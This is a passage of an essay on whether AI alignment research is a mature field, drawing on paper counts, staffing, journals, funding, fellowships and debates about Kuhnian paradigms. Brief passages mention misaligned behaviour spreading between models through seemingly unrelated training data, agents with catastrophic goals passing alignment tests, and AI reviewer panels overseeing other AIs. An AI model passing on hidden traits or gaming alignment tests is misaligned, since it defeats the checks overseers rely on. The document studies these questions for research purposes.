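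None of this changes the main finding. If half of the 2026 papers didn't belong, the share would still be about 4%, more than ten times that of 2019. The papers also had to pass review by researchers from across machine learning, most of whom have no stake in alignment. In 2009 Yudkowsky expected senior AI researchers to ignore him whatever he did, but by 2026 roughly one in twelve papers accepted at their conferences was safety work of some kind.

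### Did Friendly AI grow, or did something else replace it?

The same team then listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for those names, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to a listed group. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or 16%.

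The 2019 percentage means little, because one paper more or less would move it by 11 points. The absolute numbers are more useful. Papers with a tie went from 5 to 150, and papers without one from 4 to 804. The team estimated that it had missed about 10% of affiliations, and its list can't have been complete, but after correcting errors of that size, most of the 804 would still have no tie. So the organised safety community grew quickly, but the number of people working on safety outside it grew much faster. This is also the best evidence that McAleese's count leaves out much of the field.

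Each year, people with no visible connection to alignment's own foundations or institutes publish hundreds of papers on the subject. This supports the case that alignment is a normal research field. If only those foundations funded the work and only those institutes did it, alignment would look like a movement.

These figures are less clearly good news for Friendly AI. The line of research closest to the original programme is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of systems that pursue goals. It accounts for 27 of the 2,328 safety papers, just over 1%, compared with 657 on interpretability and 457 on alignment training (methods for training models to behave as intended). The proportion of staff in McAleese's table is almost the same. Its active agent-foundations groups are CORAL with two FTEs, Dovetail Research with five and Orthogonal with one. Together they have eight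 people out of 604, fewer than there were before MIRI closed its programme of ten. MIRI now appears in his other table, as an advocacy group.

The figure of 27 is surely an undercount, because much of this work appears on forums or in long reports rather than at conferences. Eight is probably low too, since independent researchers are easy to miss. But even if either figure were five times too low, agent foundations would still be a small part of AI safety.

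Alignment research also has real continuity with the older line of work. According to the EA Forum's entry on the AI Alignment Forum, that site, where alignment researchers have posted their work since 2018, replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. The community's main forum therefore came directly from the older work, and some of the people and the central question carried over too.

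Whether Friendly AI research grew or was replaced depends on what "Friendly AI" means, as it did for Goertzel in 2002. The broad study of how to make advanced AI good for people has grown enormously, but the narrow programme of encoding human values in a machine has not. A few people still work on that programme's problems, while a much larger group has adopted its goal and pursues it by training, testing and inspecting language models.

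Citations could show how far the newcomers belong to the same field as the veterans. If the 804 papers build on earlier alignment research, the newcomers joined an existing field. If the papers mostly cite each other and the general literature on language models, a second field grew up beside the first, and both are called "safety". The team behind the classification suggested studying citations next. Until someone does, the reported growth is consistent with either possibility.

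### A journal with a narrow door

By 2026 alignment researchers had several places to publish but were happy with none of them. The founders of the Alignment Journal listed the complaints in their plans. Traditional journals are slow, and their referees often don't know the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences reward short-term gains in performance and rush their reviews. Workshops have weak filters. On forums, a few popular posts get close scrutiny and the rest get very little. The founders wrote that no venue had a strong claim to be the standard home for alignment research. That assessment came from people in the field, and it counts somewhat against calling the field established.

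The journal began by inviting selected authors to submit. *The Alignment Journal* opened to everyone on 22 October 2026.

Eight senior editors make the Alignment Journal's scholarly decisions. According to the journal, they include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the Stanford engineer Benjamin Van Roy, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate who leads a mathematical research programme on safe agents. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI model Yudkowsky and Karnofsky had argued over, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI. Karnofsky's 2012 complaint that the Singularity Institute had few impressive endorsements would not apply to this group, several of whom had made their names elsewhere before they took up alignment.

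The editors ask that a paper's claims be correct, with caveats displayed as prominently as they deserve, and that it add to people's principled understanding of intelligent systems. It should also be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. The editors want its main claim to hold even if one deletes any particular model, dataset or benchmark. A theorem meets this requirement, as does "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test a claim of that kind. The editors would also like more negative results, such as impossibility proofs or honest reports of failed attempts.

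One of the four papers Alignment Journal had under review on opening day is about when a person can safely let a panel of AI reviewers approve another AI's actions when none of the reviewers fully shares the person's goals. Suppose one reviewer cares only about cost, another only about quality, and the person cares about both. Any change that both reviewers approve leaves the person no worse off, even though neither reviewer is aligned with the person.

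The paper proves a general version of this for rules that let an action through despite up to *k* disapprovals. Such a rule is safe exactly when, whichever *k* reviewers are removed, the person's utility can still be written as a sum of the remaining reviewers' utilities with no negative weights, plus a term that is never negative for any action the system could propose. In the example, the unanimous rule (*k* = 0) is safe because the person's utility is a sum of the two reviewers' utilities. A rule that tolerates one disapproval is unsafe because removing the quality reviewer leaves only someone who would approve cheap rubbish. The result holds for any AI system that fits its assumptions, whoever built it.

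Another of the four papers models what happens when an agent passes an idealised alignment test and then optimises the world as hard as it can. It derives conditions under which an agent with catastrophic goals would still pass. Yudkowsky was making informal versions of this argument in the 2000s, so researchers in the field are still working on the old Friendly AI questions, and this paper puts them in a form that referees can check.

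The editors normally decline five kinds of paper without sending them to referees: new benchmarks and datasets, tests of what a model can do or tends to do that offer no theoretical advance, reports of findings inside a network that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish, attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and training tricks judged mainly by performance.

Interpretability, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model), red-teaming, safeguards and tests for dangerous capabilities account for 1,495 of the 2,328 conference papers on safety, or 64%. Adding alignment training raises the share to 84%. Many of these papers contain theory and would pass the editors' initial screening, but a large part of what most people in the field do is on the list of common rejects.

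A harmless explanation is that the founders set out to serve work that existing venues neglect, and a good benchmark paper can already go to NeurIPS. Specialised journals do this in every field. A paper that only estimates the effect of a minimum wage is a poor fit for the *Journal of Economic Theory*, but that isn't evidence that economists disagree about what economics is.

The comparison is limited because economists who run regressions have dozens of other economics journals, while alignment researchers who run evaluations mostly have general machine-learning conferences. The journal with "alignment" in its name therefore does more to define the subject than one specialised journal among many would. When the founders announced their plans, one researcher asked why they had chosen that name, saying that "theoretical AI safety" described the scope better and that much of the work within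 it wasn't about alignment as such. The founders had called "AI alignment" a contested label and left it to future editors to move the boundary.

In their rules, the editors also say they are especially interested in approaches that go beyond present-day systems and might apply to future superintelligent ones. Someone who measures how often this year's models deceive their users is betting that such measurements will help with later systems, while the editors are betting that they won't help much on their own. Researchers on both sides agree about the problem and would recognise each other as colleagues, so the disagreement is no reason to deny that the field exists. It does show that they have not agreed on what counts as a contribution, which is a question about the field's methods and results.

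The journal's existence is modest evidence so far that alignment research is an established field. On the day it opened, the editors had found three of the nine referees needed for its four papers. That is not a serious failing in a new journal, but it will need a few years of publishing papers, and of researchers choosing to send it their best work, to become the field's standard venue.

The editors plan to encourage good refereeing by paying for it, which is unusual. They suggested in advance a fee of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent report. Referees would also get $100 for each week the report arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. An excellent report on a 20-page paper, delivered in two weeks and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The summaries are meant partly for outsiders, including funders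 and researchers in neighbouring fields, who now have to guess which alignment papers the specialists respect.

### Money, meetings and training

The UK's Alignment Project is the clearest sign that people outside the alignment community take the research seriously enough to fund it. It received 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants refine their plans, and then had expert reviewers and a panel assess the full proposals. The 60 winners come from 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About one application in thirteen succeeded, and grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

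Applications from 466 institutions don't show that all of them were already doing alignment research. A new fund attracts people who can describe their existing work in its terms, and AISI wanted to attract them. The Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, for instance, have a grant to test a way of training neural networks in which the outcome follows a known probability distribution. This might make it easier to steer training towards safer models, but it is also interesting as work on training in general. AISI's selection process is perhaps better evidence that alignment is a field than the number of applicants. AISI could find reviewers able to judge which of 101 serious proposals were good, whereas twenty years earlier it would have struggled to find any outside the Singularity Institute and the people close to it.

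The £27 million total makes the funding look more secure than it is. In February 2026 AISI said that a second round would open that summer. By August it had closed applications and thought a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Private funding is concentrated. Among the conference papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy and 10 credit the next most often credited philanthropic fund. Unlike chemists, many of the people in McAleese's tables would need other work if one large donor lost interest.

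Researchers also meet regularly. The *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) brought together people from companies, universities and governments in March, after earlier workshops in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans and San Francisco. Outsiders can't judge the discussion because everything said there is off the record unless the speaker agrees otherwise, but that rule probably helps researchers from rival companies talk frankly. Another conference, ODYSSEY, publishes proceedings and tried out paid referees in 2025, before the journal adopted them.

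Training has grown even faster than the number of jobs. Most newcomers enter through fellowships, where they do a short research project under an experienced mentor. MATS (2026), one of the best known, moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Its autumn fellowship lasts ten weeks and pays $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller groups. Pivotal, a smaller programme, has 129 alumni from seven cohorts and accepts about 3% of applicants. OpenAI started a pilot fellowship in September 2026.

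Fellows do publishable research. In one project, fellows in Anthropic's programme studied how a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. A model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, provided both had started from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after heavy filtering of the data.

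According to one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. This is hard to reconcile with McAleese's figures. At 21% growth, his 604 technical jobs would increase by about 127 in a year, leaving more than fifteen graduates for every new job. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of all these graduates did so, the field would gain at least 1,600 people in a year, more than McAleese's total count of technical and non-technical staff in 2025.

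Several things probably explain the gap. Some people do two or three fellowships in a row, so the number of individuals is smaller. Some go to universities, or to company teams that he undercounts. MATS is also unusually selective and prestigious, and short or remote programmes are likely to place fewer of their fellows. Even so, many of this year's fellows will probably not find a job in the field. Employers also complain that they can't find enough senior researchers to supervise the juniors they already have. A field has to train successors, and alignment plainly does, though it has many more junior researchers than senior ones, as one would expect of a subject that was tiny ten years ago.

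### How many of them are experts

Advocates of the field sometimes infer from "a thousand people work on this" that "there are a thousand experts". The table shows how much the number depends on who is counted.

| Who counts | Roughly how many |
|---|---|
| Staff of active agent-foundations groups, 2025 | 8 |
| Senior editors and advisers of the Alignment Journal, 2026 | 15 |
| People who posted on the Alignment Forum in six months of 2022 | 80 |
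| Technical staff of safety organisations, 2025 | 600, perhaps 900 to 1,200 |
| Technical and non-technical staff, 2025 | 1,100 |
| Authors of safety papers at the three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | Probably several thousand |

Nobody has published the number of authors, but it must be large. If each of the 999 papers from 2026 had just three authors who appear on no other paper, that year alone would add about 3,000 people. McAleese's count would omit most of them, but it includes non-technical staff, most of whom would not appear in a count of authors.

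Employment is the weakest of these rules. It counts a fellow hired last month as an expert but excludes a professor who has worked on the robustness of neural networks for fifteen years without calling it alignment. It would also have made Yudkowsky an expert in 2001 because he drew a salary from an institute he had helped to found. Publication at a leading conference is a better filter, since strangers have to approve the work. But they approve a single paper, often by a student with several co-authors, and most of those papers are about the behaviour of current models. A good paper on red-teaming shows that its authors know about red-teaming, but not necessarily about alignment more broadly. Yudkowsky made the same point about Daphne Koller and object-oriented Bayes nets.

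An invitation to referee can be a better sign of expertise than publication, because it can show that someone trusts a person to judge other people's work, but its value depends on who sends it. Machine-learning conferences draw many of their reviewers from the people who submit papers, so almost any author may have to review, and an invitation is little more evidence of expertise than publication. The Alignment Journal lets researchers volunteer to review a particular paper, and an editor then decides whether they know enough about it. By that stricter test, the field had three recognised experts across the four opening-day papers, with six reviewer places still to fill.

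The journal's way of choosing referees is closer to what people usually mean by a body of experts, because the editors look for people competent to judge the particular claim. It also has the weakness of the closed group that Hanson worried about, since the editors choose the referees, the funders and founders chose the editors, and nearly all of them already believed that alignment was worth studying. The journal has two advantages over the Singularity Institute of 2009. Saxe, Van Roy and Tsimerman already had reputations to lose in other subjects when they joined, and a sceptical economist can check a proof about panels of reviewers without first reading a thousand pages of blog posts.

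## The case that alignment research lacks shared methods and results

Many alignment researchers explain their disagreement over what counts as a contribution by calling their field "pre-paradigmatic", a term they take from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Some expect the field to grow out of this stage, while others think it has already settled on the wrong work.

### Kuhn's account of paradigms

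In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used electricity as one example of how a science usually begins. In the early eighteenth century, nearly every serious experimenter had his own view of what electricity was. Some thought attraction was basic and treated repulsion as a side effect. Others thought the two were equally basic, and a third group started from the way electricity runs through conductors. Each school could explain its favourite experiments but had trouble with everyone else's. Since they had no common starting point, each author had to build the subject from its foundations.

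In the 1740s experimenters discovered the Leyden jar, a glass jar with metal inside and out that could store enough charge to give a person a violent shock. None of the schools of electrical research could explain how it worked. Benjamin Franklin then proposed that electricity was a single fluid that could not cross the glass, so the inside gained a surplus while the outside lost the same amount, and touching both sides let the fluid rush back. His success impressed the other schools. His theory could not at first explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it explained enough for the next generation to take it for granted and work on the details.

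Kuhn called an achievement of this kind a paradigm. He called the detailed work that follows it normal science, in which researchers use the paradigm's methods to solve the puzzles it raises. Some puzzles remain unsolved despite these efforts. If enough of these anomalies accumulate, researchers start to question their basic assumptions, and Kuhn called this a crisis. It ends when most of them move to a new paradigm.

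Kuhn later admitted that he had used "paradigm" in more than one way. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a particular achievement that people copy, such as Franklin's account of the Leyden jar. In the broad sense, it is everything a research community shares, including its theories, methods and standards. People who argue about alignment use both senses, often without saying which.

### Why researchers call alignment pre-paradigmatic

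In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi compared his field with complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs for different kinds of problem. A new paper in complexity theory usually contains one of a few types of result, such as a proof that no method can solve a certain problem faster than some limit, a proof that a problem is as hard as any other in its class, or a new algorithm. Anyone with basic training knows how each type helps to sort problems into classes and tell the classes apart, without knowing who wrote the paper. When Shimi opened a new post on the Alignment Forum, his best guess about where it fitted in the field came from the author's name and a few keywords.

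Nate Soares, who ran MIRI for many years, wrote in 2023 that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would need far more than a quarter of the time. By his account, Yudkowsky's research programme and Paul Christiano's did not speed each other up. John Wentworth's arrival helped neither of them, Shimi's helped none of those three, and Vanessa Kosoy's work overlapped with none of the other four. Soares thought that assistants and good support might double a leading researcher's speed. He had tried several ways to get leading researchers to pursue one direction together, and had failed.

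He didn't think anyone was doing anything wrong. Few people have a promising intuition about alignment, and the space of ideas is very large, so each new person with an intuition sets off in a new direction. He thought that many fields had started like this, but he worried about how long it would take. In his deliberately crude model, every researcher's approach would work, but only after thirty years. Adding researchers would therefore never produce a solution sooner than thirty years after the first of them began.

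Some readers thought this was too gloomy, because every approach in it takes the same fixed time. Suppose instead that each approach has a constant chance of succeeding in any year, with an average wait of thirty years. If *n* people work independently, the first success takes 30/*n* years on average, so five people would need six years, the same as if their work had stacked perfectly. The truth may be in between. If every approach needs a minimum of ten years and then a random wait averaging twenty more, five people need 10 + 20/5 = 14 years on average, and a hundred people still need slightly more than ten. New directions are therefore very useful up to a point. But all these models depend on every approach working in the end, and nobody knows whether that is true.

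The lack of overlap matters more than the speed for judging the field's maturity. One reader wondered what all the leading alignment researchers would put in an elementary textbook they wrote together. Chemists who disagree about current research could still agree on most of a first-year textbook. Another reader blamed incentives. An academic who reinvents a known concept has to relate the new version to the old one or referees will reject the paper, whereas on the forums reinventing concepts is more fun and earns more votes.

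Soares's observation also had less worrying explanations. A psychologist who replied to him thought that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to reach normal science, so alignment was simply young. Another respondent pointed out that several groups were already working on interpretability, and several more on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that are too hard for a person to check. If someone has pushed an approach for years and persuaded nobody, the approach may not be very good. Soares had also chosen his examples from people known for their own distinctive visions, who are the least likely to overlap. His observation therefore applies more to the founders of research programmes than to the hundreds of people who work in someone else's.

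### How a field gets a paradigm

Wentworth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, had advised researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field to work hard at explaining their "frames", the concepts and assumptions behind their work. He thought a paradigm would eventually come out of such discussion. Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, thought this was a misreading of Kuhn. On Kwa's reading, an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that people with other approaches already consider important. He therefore advised researchers to find out which problems rival groups most want solved and use their own methods to solve them. He named five groups, those around Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau.

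Franklin's success with the Leyden jar supports Kwa. The other electricians could see that Franklin had explained the jar without first hearing a long explanation of his frame. But Kwa's advice works only if the groups have a problem they all want solved, as the electricians did with the jar.

The best candidate so far for a shared method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and engineers then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Other companies adopted the method, and many researchers have worked on its flaws, which resembles what Kuhn called normal science.

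Morgan S (2026) goes further in *Prosaic AI alignment* and describes a whole paradigm of this kind as more or less the standard way of thinking. The name comes from a 2016 essay in which Christiano argued that people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, so researchers should work out how to align systems built by known methods. That forecast has held up well, and most of the field now works on such systems.

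Kwa's test is harder to pass. Training on human feedback solved the problem of getting a model to give answers that raters like. Yudkowsky is concerned with what a system much more intelligent than its raters will do when they can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so this success did little to win him over. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. The field has a successful method for training chatbots, but its members disagree about how relevant it is to the problem they set out to solve.

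### Interpretability as a possible exception

Lee Sharkey, who works on mechanistic interpretability, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that at least this part of the field was never pre-paradigmatic. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain the computations inside a neural network. Sharkey thinks it took over an existing paradigm from neuroscience and older research on artificial networks.

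The methods of interpretability research closely match those of neuroscience. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what single cells in a cat's visual system do by finding the patterns that made them fire. Interpretability researchers search a dataset for the inputs that most strongly activate an artificial neuron. They also switch off part of a network to see what stops working, as neuroscientists do when they cool or burn part of a brain. The two fields have similar standards for a good result. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

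Sharkey also found Kuhn's cycle within the subject. From about 2012, showing that a network had any structure people could understand was a worthwhile result. Researchers then found neurons that responded to several unrelated things, and for some years they had no good way to deal with them. From 2022 they adopted the theory that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. They also adopted a method called sparse dictionary learning, which re-describes the network's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list, in the hope that each item means one thing.

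By mid-2025 this method had problems too. Nobody could say exactly what a "feature" was. When researchers made the list of features longer, ones that had looked basic split into smaller ones. Tests of whether the method helped with practical tasks gave mixed results, and Sharkey thought that a discouraging report by Smith and colleagues had finally put many people off it. He called this a crisis, though he acknowledged that the approach was still producing good work. He suggested breaking up a network's parameters instead of its activity, but warned that the methods for doing this were not yet robust enough for large models. If Sharkey has the history right, it counts against the pre-paradigmatic label, because people can only have a crisis about assumptions they share.

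He used "paradigm" in the broad sense, however, and accepted that someone who classes interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. He also thought that the inherited paradigm had not served neuroscience very well. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed why in 2017, when they tried their field's standard methods on a simulation of an old microprocessor that engineers fully understand. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only the game *Donkey Kong* from starting. A researcher who saw the same pattern in a brain might have concluded that those cells were specific to *Donkey Kong*. But transistors do simple logical operations that aren't specific to any game, so the result didn't help explain how the chip works.

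One researcher suggested saying that interpretability lacks *good* paradigms, rather than calling it "pre-paradigmatic". This puts the complaint more clearly, because interpretability researchers already agree on a good deal. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), written jointly by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several smaller groups, lists what remains to be done. Eighteenth-century researchers studying electricity would have struggled to write such a list before Franklin. Interpretability accounts for more than a quarter of the conference papers on AI safety, so "pre-paradigmatic" may be wrong for a large part of the field. But people can agree on how to study a network's insides without agreeing that this will make a superhuman system safe.

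### Whether the field should want a single paradigm

Shimi complained that alignment had no paradigm, but he also warned against choosing one too soon. He considered two ways to choose one and objected to both. First, the field could organise itself around one fundamental concept, such as agency, in the hope that understanding it would make the solution obvious. He thought it might well do so, but a science's first paradigm rarely answers the questions that later researchers consider fundamental, and moving to the next takes decades or even centuries. Powerful AI might arrive much sooner. Second, the field could fix its assumptions about what future AI will be like and what counts as good behaviour, and work only from those. This would make the problem well defined, but he thought nobody knew enough to choose the assumptions.

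Shimi wanted people to work in parallel on what kind of AI to expect, on what "well-behaved" means, and on solutions that state their assumptions about both. Readers of his post doubted that anyone held the view he was attacking, and he admitted he had met it only in private conversations. One reader thought his proposal was itself a loose paradigm. In a separate discussion, another researcher said he had given up the goal of "becoming paradigmatic" and wanted alignment to become a field that could adopt a paradigm, find its faults and replace it. He also suspected that most people who used the word had not read Kuhn.

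Another reply was that Kuhn is the wrong guide because alignment is more like engineering than science. Programmers can repeat an operation with a loop or with a function that calls itself. These are quite different ways of thinking, but they can do the same things, so it would be silly to make everyone use one of them. If alignment is like this, its many approaches are no sign of immaturity. But programmers can run both versions and see that both work. People who believe, as Yudkowsky does, that the first serious failure of a superintelligent system could leave no chance to try again can't choose between approaches by trying them out. They need a reason to trust an approach before using it, which a well-tested theory normally provides.

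### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024 Wentworth said that his hope of alignment soon finding a paradigm and then progressing much faster was "basically dead". His essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth believed that most alignment researchers were similarly choosing easy problems instead of the ones humanity had to solve to survive.

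Wentworth explained it with two imaginary graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of training or a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when, for example, someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is so hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thought Bob had made no progress on anything that mattered, but such progress is much harder to measure than output.

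A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones. One in ten of the first group has results when their funding ends, compared with eight in ten of the second, and only those with results continue. After one round, 5 people are left on the hard problems and 40 on the easy ones. After a second round, there is about one person on the hard problems for every 64 on the easy ones. This calculation doesn't depend on how important the problems are, so many researchers would end up working on debate whether it was the key to safe superintelligence or a dead end.

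Wentworth described a similar effect at companies. The head of an AI laboratory who wants to build powerful AI quickly but also needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt the ideas of whichever expert makes the two seem compatible. Wentworth also thought that individual researchers avoid hard problems. A third imaginary researcher, Carol, glimpses the core of Alice's problem, sees no way to start on it, goes back to something easier and justifies the switch afterwards.

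He blamed recruitment for much of this. Student clubs associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, had been sending ordinary science undergraduates into alignment. In his experience, people needed roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist to make any progress on the hard problems. He wanted the field to recruit such people and let them form a mostly separate community. He saw ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a start.

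The selection argument explains how a field could go wrong, but it can't show that alignment research has. Wentworth said that, under his model, the easy problems might be the right ones. He assumed they were not, and referred readers who disagreed to earlier essays. His critics mostly attacked this assumption.

One reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth called searching under the streetlight was sensible prioritisation. If a problem is ten times as important as another but a hundred times less likely to be solved by a year's work, that year is better spent on the other problem. This argument fails if the easier problem is worth nothing, which is close to what Wentworth believed about Bob's. So they disagreed mainly about whether work on present systems has any value for later, more dangerous ones. A participant in the quarrel over *PSA* thought such work has a great deal of value.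 He suggested that the best way to work on alignment might be to create "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them, and thought that better understanding and measurement could well be most of the job.

The same reviewer borrowed a reply from Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so, but a few people do good work anyway. This fairly answers anyone who judges alignment by its average paper. Funders still have to identify those few people, which is harder in a field that can't agree on what progress would look like.

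The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, the fellowship programme, but gave no figures. Even if the reviewer was right, this affects only the part of Wentworth's argument about recruitment. In Wentworth's story, Alice is talented enough to see how hard her problem is, and she leaves because of it. Recruiting more people like her would not help unless they could make progress or someone paid them to keep trying without it.

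One of ILIAD's organisers was flattered but uneasy to find the conference on one side of what he called an alignment culture war. He shared some of Wentworth's concerns, but he thought blanket dismissals were silly and called research on debate, Bob's subject, vitally important. A second reviewer found the essay insightful, especially about flinching and recruitment, but questioned its premise that the alignment field exists to solve one given problem. He thought people with good taste could also do great work by following their curiosity towards a deeper scientific understanding.

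### Alchemy or early science

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field to alchemy in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem*, which they wrote earlier that year with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like the field's present understanding or methods.

The comparison to alchemy is less insulting than it sounds, because alchemists had real skills. They could distil liquids and prepare strong acids, and one of them discovered phosphorus in 1669 while trying to make gold. But they had no theory from which they could have worked out that heating and mixing can't turn lead into gold. Similarly, engineers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests without a theory that predicts when the training will fail. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, called machine learning as a whole alchemy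 in a 2017 lecture, so alignment may simply share the weakness of the subject it depends on.

Soares wanted what he called a science of artificial minds and thought humanity's prospects were dim without one. But in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he wrote that such a science would probably make AI more powerful well before it solved alignment. If he is right, the field could mature in Kuhn's sense and still make the world more dangerous.

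In 2026 Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before taking up agent foundations, wrote the most detailed version of the complaint. In the first essay of his series *What just happened?* he wrote that most alignment research no longer even aims at scientific progress, by which he meant finding new concepts that fit together and replace an older way of seeing the subject. He thought that only agent foundations and some parts of interpretability consistently aim at this. By his account, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic had told him that the best way to follow the company's progress on alignment was to use its model Claude and see how aligned it was.

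Ngo's main argument is that superintelligent AI will be very different from anything researchers have tested, so they need theories that hold beyond the cases already studied. An engineer who improves a model by trial and error learns what works on that model. A good scientific theory can hold in conditions that its discoverer never saw. Newton worked out his laws from falling bodies and the known planets, and they later led astronomers to Neptune. Ngo blames academic habits for part of the shortage of such theories. Newton and Darwin developed their ideas in books and letters over many years, whereas modern researchers have to divide their thinking into papers and defend each one separately.

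In the second essay, Ngo traces the change to the years after 2015, when OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy began to fund the field. He agrees that Christiano was right about how people would build powerful AI, but he calls the change only a "partial paradigm shift" because he thinks it never produced a defensible research strategy. One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project to let a language model look things up online. Its leader described it as alignment work, arguing that such a model would be more honest, and several researchers joined for that reason. Ngo says much of its code later went into ChatGPT.

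Ngo acknowledges that he could seem to be promoting his own speciality, though he says he dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in the field. The more serious difficulty is that, although he credits its early researchers with deep insights into decision theory and into how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate, he concedes that nobody has yet built on these insights in ways that make their depth obvious. If maturity means having results that later work builds on, agent foundations is less mature than the engineering he criticises.

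Some of the sharpest doubts came from people who liked the theory. A former MIRI research associate, whose work supplied the main result of a paper on cooperating programs, replied that agent foundations had little connection with the AI systems companies are building now and was "only" a very enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. Another reader agreed that most current safety work was bad but expected intelligence to be too complicated for a theory as simple as those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about living things before Darwin. They could have, but people remember the subjects that turned out to have a simple theory. Ngo accepts that some others have not, and nobody yet knows which group intelligence belongs to.

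Another critic cited Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, as evidence against theorists' long-held expectation that an AI system would run into trouble when reasoning about itself. In one version of the method, a language model judges whether an example fits a written principle, and the developers train the model on that example only if it does. The model is in effect reasoning about its own future training, yet the method works well. A theorist could answer that this is a very simple kind of self-reference and that the trouble will come with much more capable systems. The same side also complained that people use words like "pre-paradigmatic" to protect their ideas from refutation, and that many of the field's standard ideas make no testable predictions until AI "takeoff", a rapid rise in AI's abilities, has begun.

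Readers of Ngo's essay also argued about whether theory has to come first. One pointed out that people built steam engines more than a century before thermodynamics existed. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research on heat, although Watt himself said that Black's theory had not suggested it to him. Either way, the early engineers could learn from boilers that burst, while Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the builders of superintelligence could not safely learn from their failures.

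### Telling a productive field from a busy one

The numbers of researchers, papers and conferences would grow whether the field was productive or merely busy, so the growth figures don't show which it is. Statistical measures of consensus can show whether researchers agree, but not whether they are right. Better evidence would have to come from outcomes that would be different if the work were worthless.

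One way to judge a result is to see who uses it. If people who disagree with a group's general approach still rely on its findings, the findings are probably worth something, because critics have no reason to favour the group. Nobody has yet traced citations between the schools of alignment on a large scale. It would be especially useful to know whether the people who train models ever use anything from agent foundations, and whether the theorists ever change an assumption because of an experiment.

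Another sign of a field's maturity is whether researchers abandon methods that don't work. In Wentworth's story, Bob never has to give up debate, because nothing could show him that it doesn't work. Interpretability looks healthier in this respect. Researchers spent years on sparse dictionaries, tried them on practical tasks, and many lost confidence when the results disappointed. Interpretability researchers can also repeat the microprocessor experiment by testing whether their methods correctly recover the workings of small networks they already understand.

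Forecasts would test both the theorists and the experimenters. Before a company releases a new model, each school could write down which safety methods it expects to keep working, which it expects to fail, and how. Skilled machine-learning researchers from outside alignment could do the same. If the alignment researchers' forecasts were no more accurate than the outsiders' over several releases, it would be hard to argue that their theories or experiments had taught them much about future systems.

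None of this would fully satisfy someone who expects a sudden change when AI becomes much more intelligent than people, because success on one model might be weak evidence of what happens after the change. But AI has already improved enormously within a few years, and each large improvement is a partial test of whether safety methods would survive such a change. If a method keeps working through several of these improvements with little adjustment, that is some evidence for Christiano's approach, but if researchers have to replace their methods every time, Wentworth and Ngo have the better case.

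## The case that alignment is not a separate field

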